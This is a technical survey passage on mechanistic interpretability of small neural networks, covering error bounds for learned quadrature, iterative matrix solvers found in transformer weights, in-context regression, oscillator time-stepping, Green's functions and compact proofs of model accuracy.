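A phase can lie outside its own rectangle because the widths come from the strengths of the neurons' connections, while the phases are wherever training put them. If several neurons in a row have rectangles wider than the gaps between their phases, the later rectangles drift away from their phases, which increases the error bound. A rectangle of width 0.054, the average gap for frequency 12, adds 0.0015 to the bound if its phase is in the middle, and six times as much if its phase lies one full width beyond the edge.

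The bound must also allow for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases. If neuron i has output phase ψᵢ, using 2φᵢ instead changes its contribution by at most wᵢ·|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|, because a cosine never changes faster than its angle. The total error from phase mismatch is therefore at most the sum of these products over all neurons.

The curve is periodic, so the row of rectangles can start anywhere, and Yip and colleagues choose the starting point that gives the smallest bound. The curve also repeats every half-turn, so the phases φ and φ + π are interchangeable. Folding the circle in half puts all the neurons on one half, where their rectangles are narrower. For frequency 12, this lowers the total bound from 0.73 to 0.59.

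The final sum does not contain a, b or c, so a few operations per neuron cover all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer. By comparison, running the layer's output step on every input pair takes about 105 million multiplications. This is the reduction in computation that premise 3 of the argument requires, at least once someone has extracted the phases and widths from the weights.

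### The published results

The table gives the bounds for the main network. Answering zero for every integral would give an average error of 0.85, the mean absolute value of (4/3)·cos(2s − t), so a non-vacuous bound must be below this.

| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on rectangle error | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Allowance for phase mismatch | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
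| Total (from unrounded figures) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Total divided by the baseline | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Measured error divided by the baseline | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

All four relative bounds are below 1, so the integral describes the absolute-value half better than no description. Most of the bound comes from the rectangles. The phase mismatch is small. Even for frequency 12, an allowance of 0.14 spread over a total width of 2π means the output phases are off by about 1.3° on average.

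The results are similar in other networks. For the 82% of network and frequency pairs whose measured errors were all below 0.1, the median bound was 0.40, compared with the baseline of 0.85, and 99% of the bounds were below the baseline. This sample is somewhat favourable because it includes only pairs from the 100 networks with matching input and output frequencies, and because the researchers selected the pairs using errors they had already measured by brute force.

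The bound is much weaker for the whole ReLU, because the integral is half as large, which lowers the baseline to 0.42, while the Lipschitz constant is still 2. Yip and colleagues report totals of 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34 for the four frequencies. The total for frequency 12 exceeds the baseline, so its bound is vacuous, and the other three are between 80% and 94% of the baseline. These totals may be too low, because they use folding, and the curve for the whole ReLU doesn't repeat every half-turn. Without folding, the totals are 0.68, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.42, so three exceed the baseline and the last roughly equals it.

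### Terms outside the bound

The published bounds also leave out several parts of the network that a full bound on the logits would need to include. Yip and colleagues list these in an appendix: the main wave's contribution through the linear half of ReLU, the constants and smaller waves in the neurons' inputs, and the path that bypasses the MLP layer. The main wave's integral through the linear half is zero, but a finite sum only comes close to zero, and they measured errors of 0.02 to 0.06 for this contribution.

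The doubled waves are the most difficult omission to address. A useful proof has to include them in the integral, where their effect has a known sign and size, and then bound the error of that more complicated integral. Treating them as residual, and relying on the fact that ReLU never magnifies a change in its input, would give too loose a bound. If the doubled wave is 15% as large as the main one, this method allows for a change of up to 0.15 × 2π, or 0.94, in the sum for the whole ReLU. That allowance alone could exceed the target wave's peak of 0.67, which would make the bound useless even though the doubled wave helps the network.

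### Evenly spaced phases and aliasing

Yip and colleagues say their bound is loose because they do not fully understand the numerical integration. The sum overweights parts of the curve where rectangles are crowded and underweights parts where they are sparse. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers did not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

The simplest case to analyse has N evenly spaced phases and equal widths. For a periodic function this is the trapezium (or trapezoidal) rule, and its error has an exact formula. Trefethen and Weideman (2014) derive the formula in *The Exponentially Convergent Trapezoidal Rule* by splitting the function into waves. A wave with n full cycles around the circle has an integral of zero, and its values at N evenly spaced nodes also add up to zero unless n is a multiple of N. A wave with exactly N cycles has the same value at every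 node, so the rule integrates it as if it were constant. This is called aliasing, and the error of the rule is the total contribution of the waves with N, 2N, 3N, ... cycles.

The rule is therefore exact for any function made only of waves with fewer than N cycles. It is also very accurate for smooth functions, because their higher waves are tiny. Trefethen and Weideman integrate exp(cos θ) over the circle with 12 nodes and get an error of about 7 × 10⁻¹². ReLU's corner prevents this accuracy, because the waves in a curve with a corner shrink only as 1/n², where n is the number of cycles. With evenly spaced phases, the learned rule's error would likewise fall as 1/N².

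The table below adds the rectangle bound to the earlier example for the whole ReLU, where a + b and c are both zero and the exact integral is 2/3. The bound simplifies to 2π²/N when every phase is in the middle of its rectangle.

| Number of phases N | Value of the rule | Actual error | Rectangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.785 | 0.119 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.027 | 1.23 |
| 32 | 0.673 | 0.006 | 0.62 |

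The actual error is close to 6.6/N², so the bound is about 3N times too large. With 32 phases it is nearly 100 times too large, and the ratio grows as neurons are added. The bound is loose because the Lipschitz constant allows the curve to be above the rectangle on both sides of every phase. The real curve mostly slopes through the top of each rectangle, so the excess on one side cancels the shortfall on the other.

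### Unevenly spaced phases

The trained phases are not evenly spaced, and the theory of uneven nodes mostly concerns a different rule. In *Trigonometric Interpolation and Quadrature in Perturbed Points*, Austin and Trefethen (2016) start from an even grid and move each node by at most a fraction α of the spacing, with α < 1/2. They then compute new node weights by fitting a sum of sines and cosines through the function's values and integrating it exactly. If the function has σ derivatives (σ can be fractional) and σ > 4α, the error shrinks at least as fast as N^(4α − σ).

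A curve with a ReLU corner has one derivative in this sense, so the theorem covers it only if every node moves by less than a quarter of the spacing. If the nodes can move by up to a tenth of the spacing, the guaranteed rate is N^(−0.6), which is slower than the simple rectangle bound. Austin and Trefethen conjecture that 4α can be replaced by 2α, but the learned phases are unlikely to satisfy the theorem's conditions even then, because the standard deviation of their gaps is almost as large as the mean. If each node had moved by less than half the spacing, no gap could exceed twice the mean, so a spread this large would require almost every gap to be near zero or near twice the mean.

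The network also doesn't use node weights of this kind. *On the stability of unevenly spaced samples for interpolation and quadrature* (2022) proves that, with enough nodes, even a tiny displacement of the nodes can make one of the fitted weights negative. In a modular addition network, a negative node weight would flip the sign of a neuron's output wave, shifting its phase by half a turn, so the output phase would no longer be twice the input phase. A network with doubled phases therefore has positive node weights and has to achieve its accuracy in some other way.

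### A bound from the balance of the phases

The aliasing argument also works for irregular phases and unequal widths. The bound that follows is derived directly from standard Fourier analysis. It is not a published result, and nobody has tested it on the trained weights.

Write θ for s + φ and δ for 2s − t, the angle by which an answer misses the correct one. The ReLU of a cosine is a known sum of waves:

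ReLU[cos θ] = 1/π + ½cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ − (2/15π)cos 4θ + (2/35π)cos 6θ − …

Multiplying it by the output wave cos(2θ − δ) moves each wave up and down by two cycles. One of the resulting terms is constant, and it gives the exact integral, (2/3)·cos δ. Every other term should add up to zero over the neurons. How far a wave with n cycles is from doing so depends only on the phases and widths, through the imbalance

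Bₙ = √[(Σ wᵢ·cos nφᵢ)² + (Σ wᵢ·sin nφᵢ)²] / 2π

The imbalance is 0 if the neurons cancel the wave completely and 1 if they all have the same phase. Multiplying each imbalance by the largest possible size of its wave, and dividing by the peak of 2/3, gives

error, as a share of the peak ≤ 2.36·B₁ + 3.2·B₂ + 2.36·B₃ + 1.09·B₄ + 0.25·B₆ + 0.12·B₈ + …

The odd terms come from the linear half of ReLU and stop at B₃. The same formula without them bounds the absolute-value half. For even n from 4 upwards, the multiplier is 3/((n − 2)² − 1) + 3/((n + 2)² − 1), which shrinks quickly. An analyst can therefore calculate the imbalances up to some even number K and assume the worst, an imbalance of 1, for all the rest. This adds at most

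(3/2)·[1/(K − 1) + 1/(K + 3)]

or 1.5% of the peak for K = 200. With 116 neurons, the calculation takes about 12,000 sines and as many cosines, and it still covers every input.

Only the first four imbalances have large multipliers. In the network of He and colleagues, the corresponding unweighted averages were all close to zero. The network's neurons had nearly equal magnitudes, so weighting the averages should make little difference. With the activation x², only the terms for two and four cycles would remain, and three evenly spaced phases would be enough to give the exact integral.

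Koksma's inequality, another classical option, bounds the error by the curve's total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls) times the discrepancy, which measures how unevenly the nodes cover the circle. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the total width of the neurons passed and the distance travelled when going around the circle from some starting point. For the whole ReLU, the total variation is at most 3.1. Koksma's inequality needs no Lipschitz constant, so it would also apply to networks whose weights form square waves. However, it uses only the worst stretch of the circle and does not account for the curve's shape.

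Calculating the three bounds for 116 phases with equal widths shows how much they differ. All figures are for the whole ReLU and are given as fractions of the target's peak.

| | Evenly spaced phases | Random phases (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.07% | 30% |
| Bound from imbalances, K = 200 | 1.5% | 80% |
| Koksma's inequality | 13% | 170% |
| Rectangle bound, without folding | 26% | 250% |

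The last column gives the actual error for a single input, whereas the bounds cover the worst input, so the bound from imbalances is less loose than it looks. This bound is the tightest because it compares the gaps in the phases with the particular waves in the curve. Phases can be quite irregular without causing much error, as long as the waves with one, two, three and four cycles nearly cancel.

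The measured errors allow a rough estimate of this bound for the trained network. Combining Yip and colleagues' measurements for the cosine and sine parts of the output gives an error in the absolute-value half of no more than about 5% of the peak for any answer, which implies that B₂ is below about 0.02 and B₄ below about 0.06. If the higher imbalances are no worse than those of random phases, the bound would be around 20% of the peak, compared with 30% to 44% for the published one. The phase mismatch would add 4% to 11%, though an analyst who used the measured output phases in the sums would not need a separate allowance for it.

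### Quadrature or luck

Random phases also roughly approximate the integral, so the small measured errors are evidence of a learned integration rule only if random phases would rarely produce errors that small. On the absolute-value half, 116 random phases with equal widths typically give an error of 21% of the peak, compared with at most about 5% for the trained network.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Random phases would give an imbalance B₂ below 0.02 only about 5% of the time for a single frequency, and less than once in 100,000 times for all four. In the replications, 82% of the network-frequency pairs had all their errors below 0.1 on the scale where the peak is 4/3, whereas random phases would typically give an error of 0.28.

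The published bounds also show that the network is better than random. With random phases and equal widths, the folded rectangle bound would typically be about 0.8, close to the baseline of 0.85, whereas the trained network's values are 0.34 to 0.46. The gaps between phases look almost random, so the widths probably compensate for them, with isolated neurons having stronger connections than crowded ones. Calculating B₂ with the trained widths and again with equal widths would test this. A much larger value with equal widths would mean that training had adjusted the widths to suit the phases, as a good quadrature rule does.

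Evenly spaced phases would reduce the error much further, but training may put little pressure on the network to reach that accuracy, because it already answers every sum correctly. It is also unclear how the error depends on the number of neurons, N, because Yip and colleagues' networks all have 512. There is therefore no measured order of convergence to compare with the Monte Carlo rate of 1/√N or the trapezium rule's 1/N².

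### From integration error to correct answers

A non-vacuous bound shows that the integral is a reasonable description of the layer, but not that the network answers correctly, which premise 4 requires. If the four key frequencies have equal strength and each target wave has a peak of 1, the margin of 2.11 allows an error of about 26% of the peak at each frequency.

The published bounds are relative to the average size of the integral, which is 2/π of its peak. As shares of the peak, they are 44%, 31%, 35% and 30%. They add up to 1.40, which is more than half the margin, so they fail the test. The measured errors are 2% to 3% of the peak after the same conversion, or about 5% if one combines the cosine and sine parts, so they pass easily. The network's integration is accurate enough, but the published bounds aren't tight enough to prove it.

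This test is stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes that the errors in two logits can both be as large as possible and in opposite directions. Both logits come from the same neurons, so their errors are related. For two answers c and c′, with t′ equal to ωc′, the difference between their output waves is

cos(t + 2φ) − cos(t′ + 2φ) = 2·sin((t′ − t)/2)·sin((t + t′)/2 + 2φ)

The last factor is another wave with doubled phase, and the rectangle bound holds for any starting phase. The error in the logit difference is therefore at most the original bound multiplied by 2·|sin(πk(c − c′)/p)|. When two answers are close together on a circle, the sine factor is small, so the error shrinks along with the gap between their logits.

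Checking all 29 possible offsets with this formula raises the permitted error from 26% to 54% of the peak. The hardest wrong answer is still the one that is off by 19. All four published bounds are now small enough to prove every answer correct in an idealised network with equal strengths, no contribution from the linear half of ReLU, and waves of the same height for every pair of inputs. The bounds for the whole ReLU, which are 51% to 83% of the peak, still fail.

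The absolute-value half violates the assumption about the height of the waves, because its output for each frequency also contains the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which both tests ignore. This factor reduces the error and the signal equally within one frequency, but it can weaken the frequencies that best separate two answers and leave the others strong. For example, when a and b differ by 4 and the wrong answer is off by 20, the correct answer's lead is only 0.34. The published bounds allow an error of 0.38 in that lead, so they cannot rule out a mistake. In the trained network, the doubled waves strengthen the correct answer for such pairs, but mainly through the linear half of ReLU, which the published bounds leave out.

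## Solvers and time-stepping rules learned from data

Quadrature computes its answer in a single sum, but many other numerical schemes repeat one step, either to improve a guess at a fixed answer or to move a changing quantity forward in time. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the same residual stream, so a layer could carry out one step of such a scheme. Researchers have read an iterative solver from the weights of small transformers, and there is a convergence theorem for a version of that solver. The evidence that transformers use textbook time-stepping methods is weaker.

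### Newton's iteration

Suppose a computer can multiply and subtract but not divide, and has to find 1/a. Newton's iteration starts from a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x(2 − ax)

The relative error of the guess is r = 1 − ax. After one step it is 1 − ax(2 − ax), which equals (1 − ax)², so each step squares the relative error. The table compares this iteration with a simpler one that adds 0.3·(1 − ax) to the guess at each step. Both approximate 1/3, starting from 0.3.

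| Step | Newton's iteration | Relative error | Simpler iteration | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.33333333 | 0.00000001 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 |

The simpler iteration gains one correct digit per step, while Newton's doubles the number of correct digits. An iteration's order of convergence is the power to which each step raises the error, so Newton's iteration has order 2 and the simpler one has order 1. Newton's iteration works only if the first guess lies between 0 and 2/a. A first guess of 0.7 has a relative error of −1.1, which grows in magnitude when squared.

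The same formula inverts a matrix A if X(2I − AX) replaces x(2 − ax), where I is the identity matrix. Numerical analysts call this the Newton–Schulz iteration, and *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) analyses how rounding errors build up in it. The iteration needs only multiplication and subtraction, so a network whose layers can multiply their inputs together could perform it.

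### A matrix solver in trained transformers

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing corner of a matrix. The network is given a block A, a block B below it and a block C to its right, and predicts the remaining block D. If the blocks are single numbers, with A = 3, B = 6 and C = 2, then D = BC/A = 4, which puts the rows in proportion. In general, D = WC, where W is the matrix that turns A into B. Linear regression is the special case in which A holds the known inputs, B their outputs and C a new input.

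The networks used linear attention, which omits the softmax of ordinary attention, and had no MLP layers. Each layer could only multiply blocks and add the results to the running total. In the main experiments, A was 18 × 18 and D was 2 × 2. The networks trained on about 20 million random matrices, with the mean squared error in D as the only training loss.

To find the algorithm, Lutz and colleagues simplified the weights in stages and checked that the error stayed low:

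1. They removed attention heads. Going from eight heads per layer to one made little difference.
2. They combined the four weight matrices of each head into two products, set small entries to zero and rounded the others to two or three shared values.
3. The two products were then almost diagonal, with only three constants per layer. Putting these into the formula for the layer and comparing layers gave a single update rule.

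The rule changes all four blocks at once:

A ← A − ηρ·AAᵀA

B ← B − ηρ·BAᵀA

C ← C − γρ·AAᵀC

D ← D + γρ·BAᵀC

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, η and γ are constants, and ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. D starts at zero. (The extracted version has a minus sign in the last line, which gives D with its sign reversed. The proof uses a plus.)

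In the example with single numbers and γ = 1, one step gives C = 0 and D = 4, the right answer. Matrices are harder because they stretch some directions more than others, and no single value of ρ works for every direction. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. The first two lines of the rule reduce κ by shrinking the strongly stretched directions more than the weak ones, and the last two lines use the evened-out blocks to fill in D.

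Suppose η = 1/3, γ = 1, and A stretches one direction half as much as the direction it stretches most. Let s be the ratio of these two stretches, which starts at 0.5. Each step changes s to s(3 − s²)/2, a form of the Newton–Schulz iteration. The same step multiplies the missing part of the answer in the weaker direction by 1 − s². Without the first two lines, s would stay at 0.5, and the rule would be ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a guess in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

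| Step | Relative stretch s before the step | Missing part, full rule | Missing part, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 9.7% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.47% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.9991 | 0.0009% | 24% |

Lutz and colleagues prove that with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the number of steps needed to bring the error below ε grows as log κ + log log(1/ε). The first term is the time it takes to even out the stretches. The second comes from the squaring phase and is so small that going from 10 correct digits to 20 takes about one more step. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ²·log(1/ε). The proof is short because the rule never mixes directions, so the error in each one is a product of factors 1 − s². (The explicit step count in the paper assumes that κ falls three times faster than its own lemma shows, but this doesn't affect the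 logarithms.)

The networks learned the same core update under two other constraints. When attention could use only five dimensions, the network compressed A and B with what looked like a random projection before applying the update. The fit was looser, since two parts of the weights that should contain the same projection differed by 28%. When each attention head saw only one machine's share of the data, each head applied the update locally and the network averaged the resulting C and D blocks. For this version, the theorem gives a slower rate, proportional to log(1/ε), unless the machines' data point in completely different directions.

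### Trained constants outside the theorem

This is the clearest case of researchers finding a scheme in trained weights and then working out its error theory. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had already found the update for a single missing number and named it GD⁺⁺. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) then proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that it can converge at second order, and Lutz and colleagues extended the result to blocks. Both theorems concern well-chosen constants, which differ from the constants learned in training.

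The trained networks have η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9, compared with 1/3 and 1 in the theorem. In the theorem, ρ depends on the norm ‖A‖ of each input matrix. Fixed weights cannot adjust ρ for each matrix, so each layer has a single scale, close to the largest norm in a typical training batch.

These differences matter for some inputs. If the norm of A equals the built-in scale, η = 1 removes A's strongest direction in the first step, while γ = 1.9 overshoots and leaves an error of 90% there. Later layers have almost nothing left in that direction to correct it with. If the norm is 3% above the scale, the first step makes the error in that direction larger than at the start. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss and suggest that the solver fails to converge when ‖A‖ is unusually large, which fits this calculation. They also found that the extracted algorithm tolerates step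 sizes up to twice the intended size, but the trained η is three times the theorem's.

The larger constants probably help a network with few layers. Under the theorem's rule, a weak direction gains on the strongest by at most a factor of 1.5 per step. The training matrices had condition numbers of about 1,000, so solving for the weakest direction to within 1% would take around 20 steps. With η = 1, a weak direction can gain a factor of 2.6 per step, but it would still need about seven steps to catch up, more than the four layers in the published comparison. The networks can still have a low average error because weak directions usually contribute little to D.

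The residual is also larger than premise 1 requires. The average squared difference between the rule and the network's activations was at most 0.00053 per entry. Simplifying the constants changed the predictions by an average squared difference of 0.00035, about a third of the network's own squared error of 0.001. Both figures are averages, so the differences on individual inputs may be larger.

An analyst may still be able to derive a bound for the trained constants. After simplification, the missing part in each direction depends only on the initial stretch, so the analyst could follow every stretch from zero up to the built-in scale through the layers and take the worst result. The bound would hold only for matrices whose stretches fall within a stated range, and the analyst would still have to add the residual.

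### Gradient descent or Newton's method

The same solver also appears in a longer debate about in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The standard test is linear regression, where the prompt lists input-output pairs related by unknown coefficients and the model must predict the output for a new input. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed that one linear attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on such examples, and argued that trained transformers work this way.

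In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers improve too quickly to be running gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on problems with 20 unknowns, fitted a new readout after each layer, and compared the predictions with those of known algorithms. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, whereas the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth. On data with a condition number of 100, the transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge.

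However, these comparisons use predictions rather than weights. BFGS, another fast optimisation method, tracked the layers similarly, so Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. Their hand-built transformer needs k + 8 layers for k Newton iterations. With 12 layers it can run only four iterations, far fewer than 21, so the trained network must work differently.

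The theorem of Vladymyrov and colleagues removes much of the conflict between the gradient descent and Newton's method descriptions, since both can be true of the same weights. GD⁺⁺ is gradient descent on data that each layer has first made better conditioned, and it converges at the same rate as Newton's method.

By 2025 researchers had turned to asking whether ordinary transformers run any such algorithm accurately. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with five unknowns. The mean squared error levelled off near 10⁻⁸, and going from 32 to 64 layers hardly reduced it. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller. When they made the outputs in the prompt ten times larger, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose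 by a factor of 10⁸. A fixed number of gradient descent steps, started from zero, would raise it by a factor of only 100.

They trace part of the problem to multiplication, which each step of gradient descent requires. A single softmax attention head cannot square its input exactly, but linear attention can multiply. With a special training method, a three-layer linear attention model learned one step of gradient descent so precisely that repeating it reduced the squared error to about 10⁻¹³. Because the researchers trained the model directly on that step, the result shows that a network can learn the step precisely, but not that it would do so without such training.

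Later work suggests that the answer depends on the architecture and the data. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) accurately predicts a linear attention network's final loss by treating each layer as one gradient descent step. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a similar correspondence for softmax attention with long prompts. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that applying a linear transformer more times during training moves it towards a general gradient descent solver, which also does better on unfamiliar data. For logistic regression, where the outputs are categories, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) identifies a variant of gradient descent whose step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

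Very small networks may not iterate. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a trained transformer is about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent, although it appears too small to carry them out. The paper attributes this accuracy to the network computing the exact formula for the best-fitting line. But *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs weights for such a formula and finds that their output nearly equals that of two steps of gradient descent, so here too accuracy alone cannot identify the method.

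### The harmonic oscillator

A time-stepping rule takes the current state of a system and computes its state a time Δt later. Engineers build such rules into neural ordinary differential equations, but a standard transformer would have to learn one. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tested this with the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring without friction. Its position x and velocity v satisfy

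dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x

where ω sets the frequency. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers, to predict the next position and velocity from earlier ones. The frequency and the time step varied between series.

The matrix M turns the state (x, v) into its rate of change, and three standard methods could use it to produce the prediction. A linear multistep method combines several past states and their rates of change, using the matrix MΔt. A Taylor expansion multiplies the current state by the first few terms of 1 + MΔt + (MΔt)²/2 + …. The matrix exponential method multiplies it by e^(MΔt), the sum of the whole series. Each method has an intermediate, a quantity computed between input and output. For the Taylor method, the researchers used (MΔt)³.

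They set four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden states encode the intermediate (highest R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Networks that encode it better also predict better (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| The intermediate explains the variation in the hidden states (highest R²) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
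| Predictions beat guessing after an intervention (networks out of 25) | 11 | 11 | 18 |

For the intervention, the researchers fitted a linear map from the intermediate to a hidden state, then replaced the real hidden state with the map's output. "Guessing" meant always predicting the dataset's average. The matrix exponential succeeded most often, with errors about ten times smaller than those of the other methods. It also worked best when the researchers changed the time step inside the intermediate to see whether the predictions followed. They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential.

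The results fit that conclusion, but they say more about what the networks compute than about how. For this oscillator the exponential is

e^(MΔt) = [cos θ, (sin θ)/ω; −ω·sin θ, cos θ], with θ = ωΔt

and multiplying the current state by it gives the exact solution. Every accurate predictor has to produce the same result. Two earlier steps are generally enough to work out all four entries by solving linear equations, as in in-context regression. A network that did this could pass all four criteria without using the differential equation or calculating an exponential. Its error would come from estimating the entries, and no theorem about a time-stepping scheme would bound it.

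Probes can also find quantities that a network doesn't use. Kantamneni and colleagues created artificial hidden states from the exponential alone and found that the multistep and Taylor intermediates scored about as well as in the real networks. The exponential could be a by-product in the same way. For example, positions on a frictionless spring satisfy

next position = 2·cos θ × current position − previous position

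and the coefficient is twice an entry of the exponential. A network that used this recurrence would encode part of the exponential without applying the matrix.

A better reason to reject the Taylor method is that some time steps were nearly a full period long. After half a period, a mass released from rest at position 1 should be at −1, but a third-order Taylor expansion gives −3.9.

The criteria also had mixed results on a simpler task, in which the output is w times the input for an unknown w. The intervention worked fully in 4 of 25 networks and partly in 5. With friction added to the oscillator, the exponential's scores fell to 0.54 on the first criterion and 0.16 on the third. The three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states, and the researchers suggest that the networks may use a method outside their list. Networks trained on springs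 that oscillate as they slow down could also predict the motion of springs with so much friction that they never oscillate. The two-step recurrence would explain this, because both kinds of motion follow it, with different coefficients.

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, examined such recurrences in a much smaller network, with one attention head and no MLP layer. It predicts the next position of a lightly damped spring from the last two. Softmax attention gives both past positions positive weights, and a single output weight multiplies both, so their coefficients in the prediction must have the same sign. For a stiff spring sampled 25 times a second, both true coefficients are negative, and the network learned the motion and its frequency of 7.1 Hz. For a spring a quarter as stiff, one coefficient is positive and the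 other negative, and the network failed. Adding a second head with an output weight of the opposite sign fixed this.

Another experiment used two connected masses with only one visible. This system has two frequencies, so the visible position generally follows a recurrence with four past values. The network failed when given three past values and succeeded with four. These experiments are stronger evidence about mechanism than the probes, because we can work out from the layer's algebra in advance which cases should fail. However, they used a far simpler network that received no velocities.

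### Green's functions in trained weights

Another kind of learned solver handles differential equations in space. For example, a string fixed at both ends under a load f(x) sags by u(x), which satisfies −k·u″ = f, where k is the tension. A push at a single point bends the string into a tent shape, which is the Green's function for that point. Since the equation is linear, the sag under any load is an integral of these tents, weighted by the load. On a grid of points the integral becomes u = Af, where each column of the matrix A contains one tent and each row is a quadrature rule for the sag at one point.

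*Data-driven discovery of Green's functions with human-understandable deep learning* (2021) designed networks to represent the Green's function. *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* (Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang, 2025; ICML 2026 proceedings) looked for the Green's function in models that weren't designed to represent it. The simplest of these models is a single matrix W, trained so that Wf matches the solution u. Trained on cubic polynomial loads, W reached an error near the limit of computer arithmetic and looked roughly like A, but it failed on other loads.

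They prove that gradient descent converges to

W = A·P + W₀·(I − P)

where W₀ is the starting matrix and P projects a load onto the space of functions that the training loads span. W is therefore correct inside that space and keeps its starting values outside it, however much data there is. On a grid with 22 points, cubic polynomials span only 4 of the 22 dimensions. Random piecewise-linear loads span them all, and training on these recovered A. The inverse of W then had its large entries in a narrow band around the diagonal, like the standard finite-difference formula for a second derivative, which uses only neighbouring points.

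The same test works on nonlinear models if one applies a load at a single grid point and plots the output. After training on piecewise-linear loads, a multilayer perceptron and DeepONet, an architecture for learning solutions of differential equations, produced tent-shaped outputs. After training on cubic polynomials, the outputs had no visible structure, despite the low training error. The Fourier neural operator showed some structure, but only after training on one set of cosine loads.

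Queiruga and colleagues then trained each type of model on each of 25 families of functions and tested it on all of them. The linear model's error rose by a factor of about 10¹⁰ when the test functions were outside the training space. The multilayer perceptron usually failed even on families contained in its training family. Adding the differential equation to the training loss did not remove the problem. Which new problems a model could solve depended more on the function space of the training data than on the amount of data.

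The convergence rates in the paper are for a different model, which has a built-in finite-difference formula of order q and learns only the constant k. For polynomial loads of degree q or higher, the error in k provably shrinks as the grid spacing to the power q. The measured errors followed this trend but were smaller than predicted. Training on higher-degree polynomials improved the linear model but made this one worse, because the formula's truncation error went into k. The rates confirm the theory for a designed scheme, so the order of convergence for a learned scheme is still missing.

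The matrix model allows a guaranteed bound on the error. For any load, the error is at most the largest factor by which W − A can stretch a vector, times the size of the load, plus the error of the grid itself. Computing this factor takes one pass over a small matrix, and the bound covers every load on the grid. But it requires A, and anyone who has A can solve the equation without the network. If the equation is unknown, an analyst can still check whether the inverse of W has a narrow band. A narrow band is evidence of a local physical law, but it doesn't limit the error.

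## Proving how accurate a whole model is from its mechanism

A compact proof gives a lower limit on the accuracy of a whole network, meaning the share of inputs that it answers correctly, whereas the error bounds on learned quadrature cover one part of a network at a time. The proof's conclusion is weaker than that of the four-premise argument, because the analyst counts the inputs on which the error provably stays small enough rather than showing that it does so on every input.

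### A program that bounds accuracy

A compact proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the interpretation of the network is mistaken, though it may then be too low to be useful.

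Two such programs require no understanding of the network. One returns 0 for every network, which is always a valid lower bound and takes almost no computation. The other, brute force, runs the network on every possible input to find its exact accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes that an analyst who understands a network should be able to improve on both by proving a high bound in few operations. For example, someone who can prove that a network ignores the order of its inputs needs to check each combination of inputs in only one order.

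Every interpretation leaves out some parts of the network. Researchers often test whether the omitted parts matter by ablation, which means setting them to zero or to their average and seeing whether the network still works. A proof has to assume that these parts take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, because the real network still contains them. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation".

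### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and each network saw fewer than 2.5% of them in training. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on all sequences.

The networks attend to large numbers and copy them. The head divides its attention among the numbers, giving each one about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one smaller. In the sequence 20, 50, 48, 20, the 50 therefore gets about 92% of the attention. The head then raises the logit of each number in proportion to its share. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

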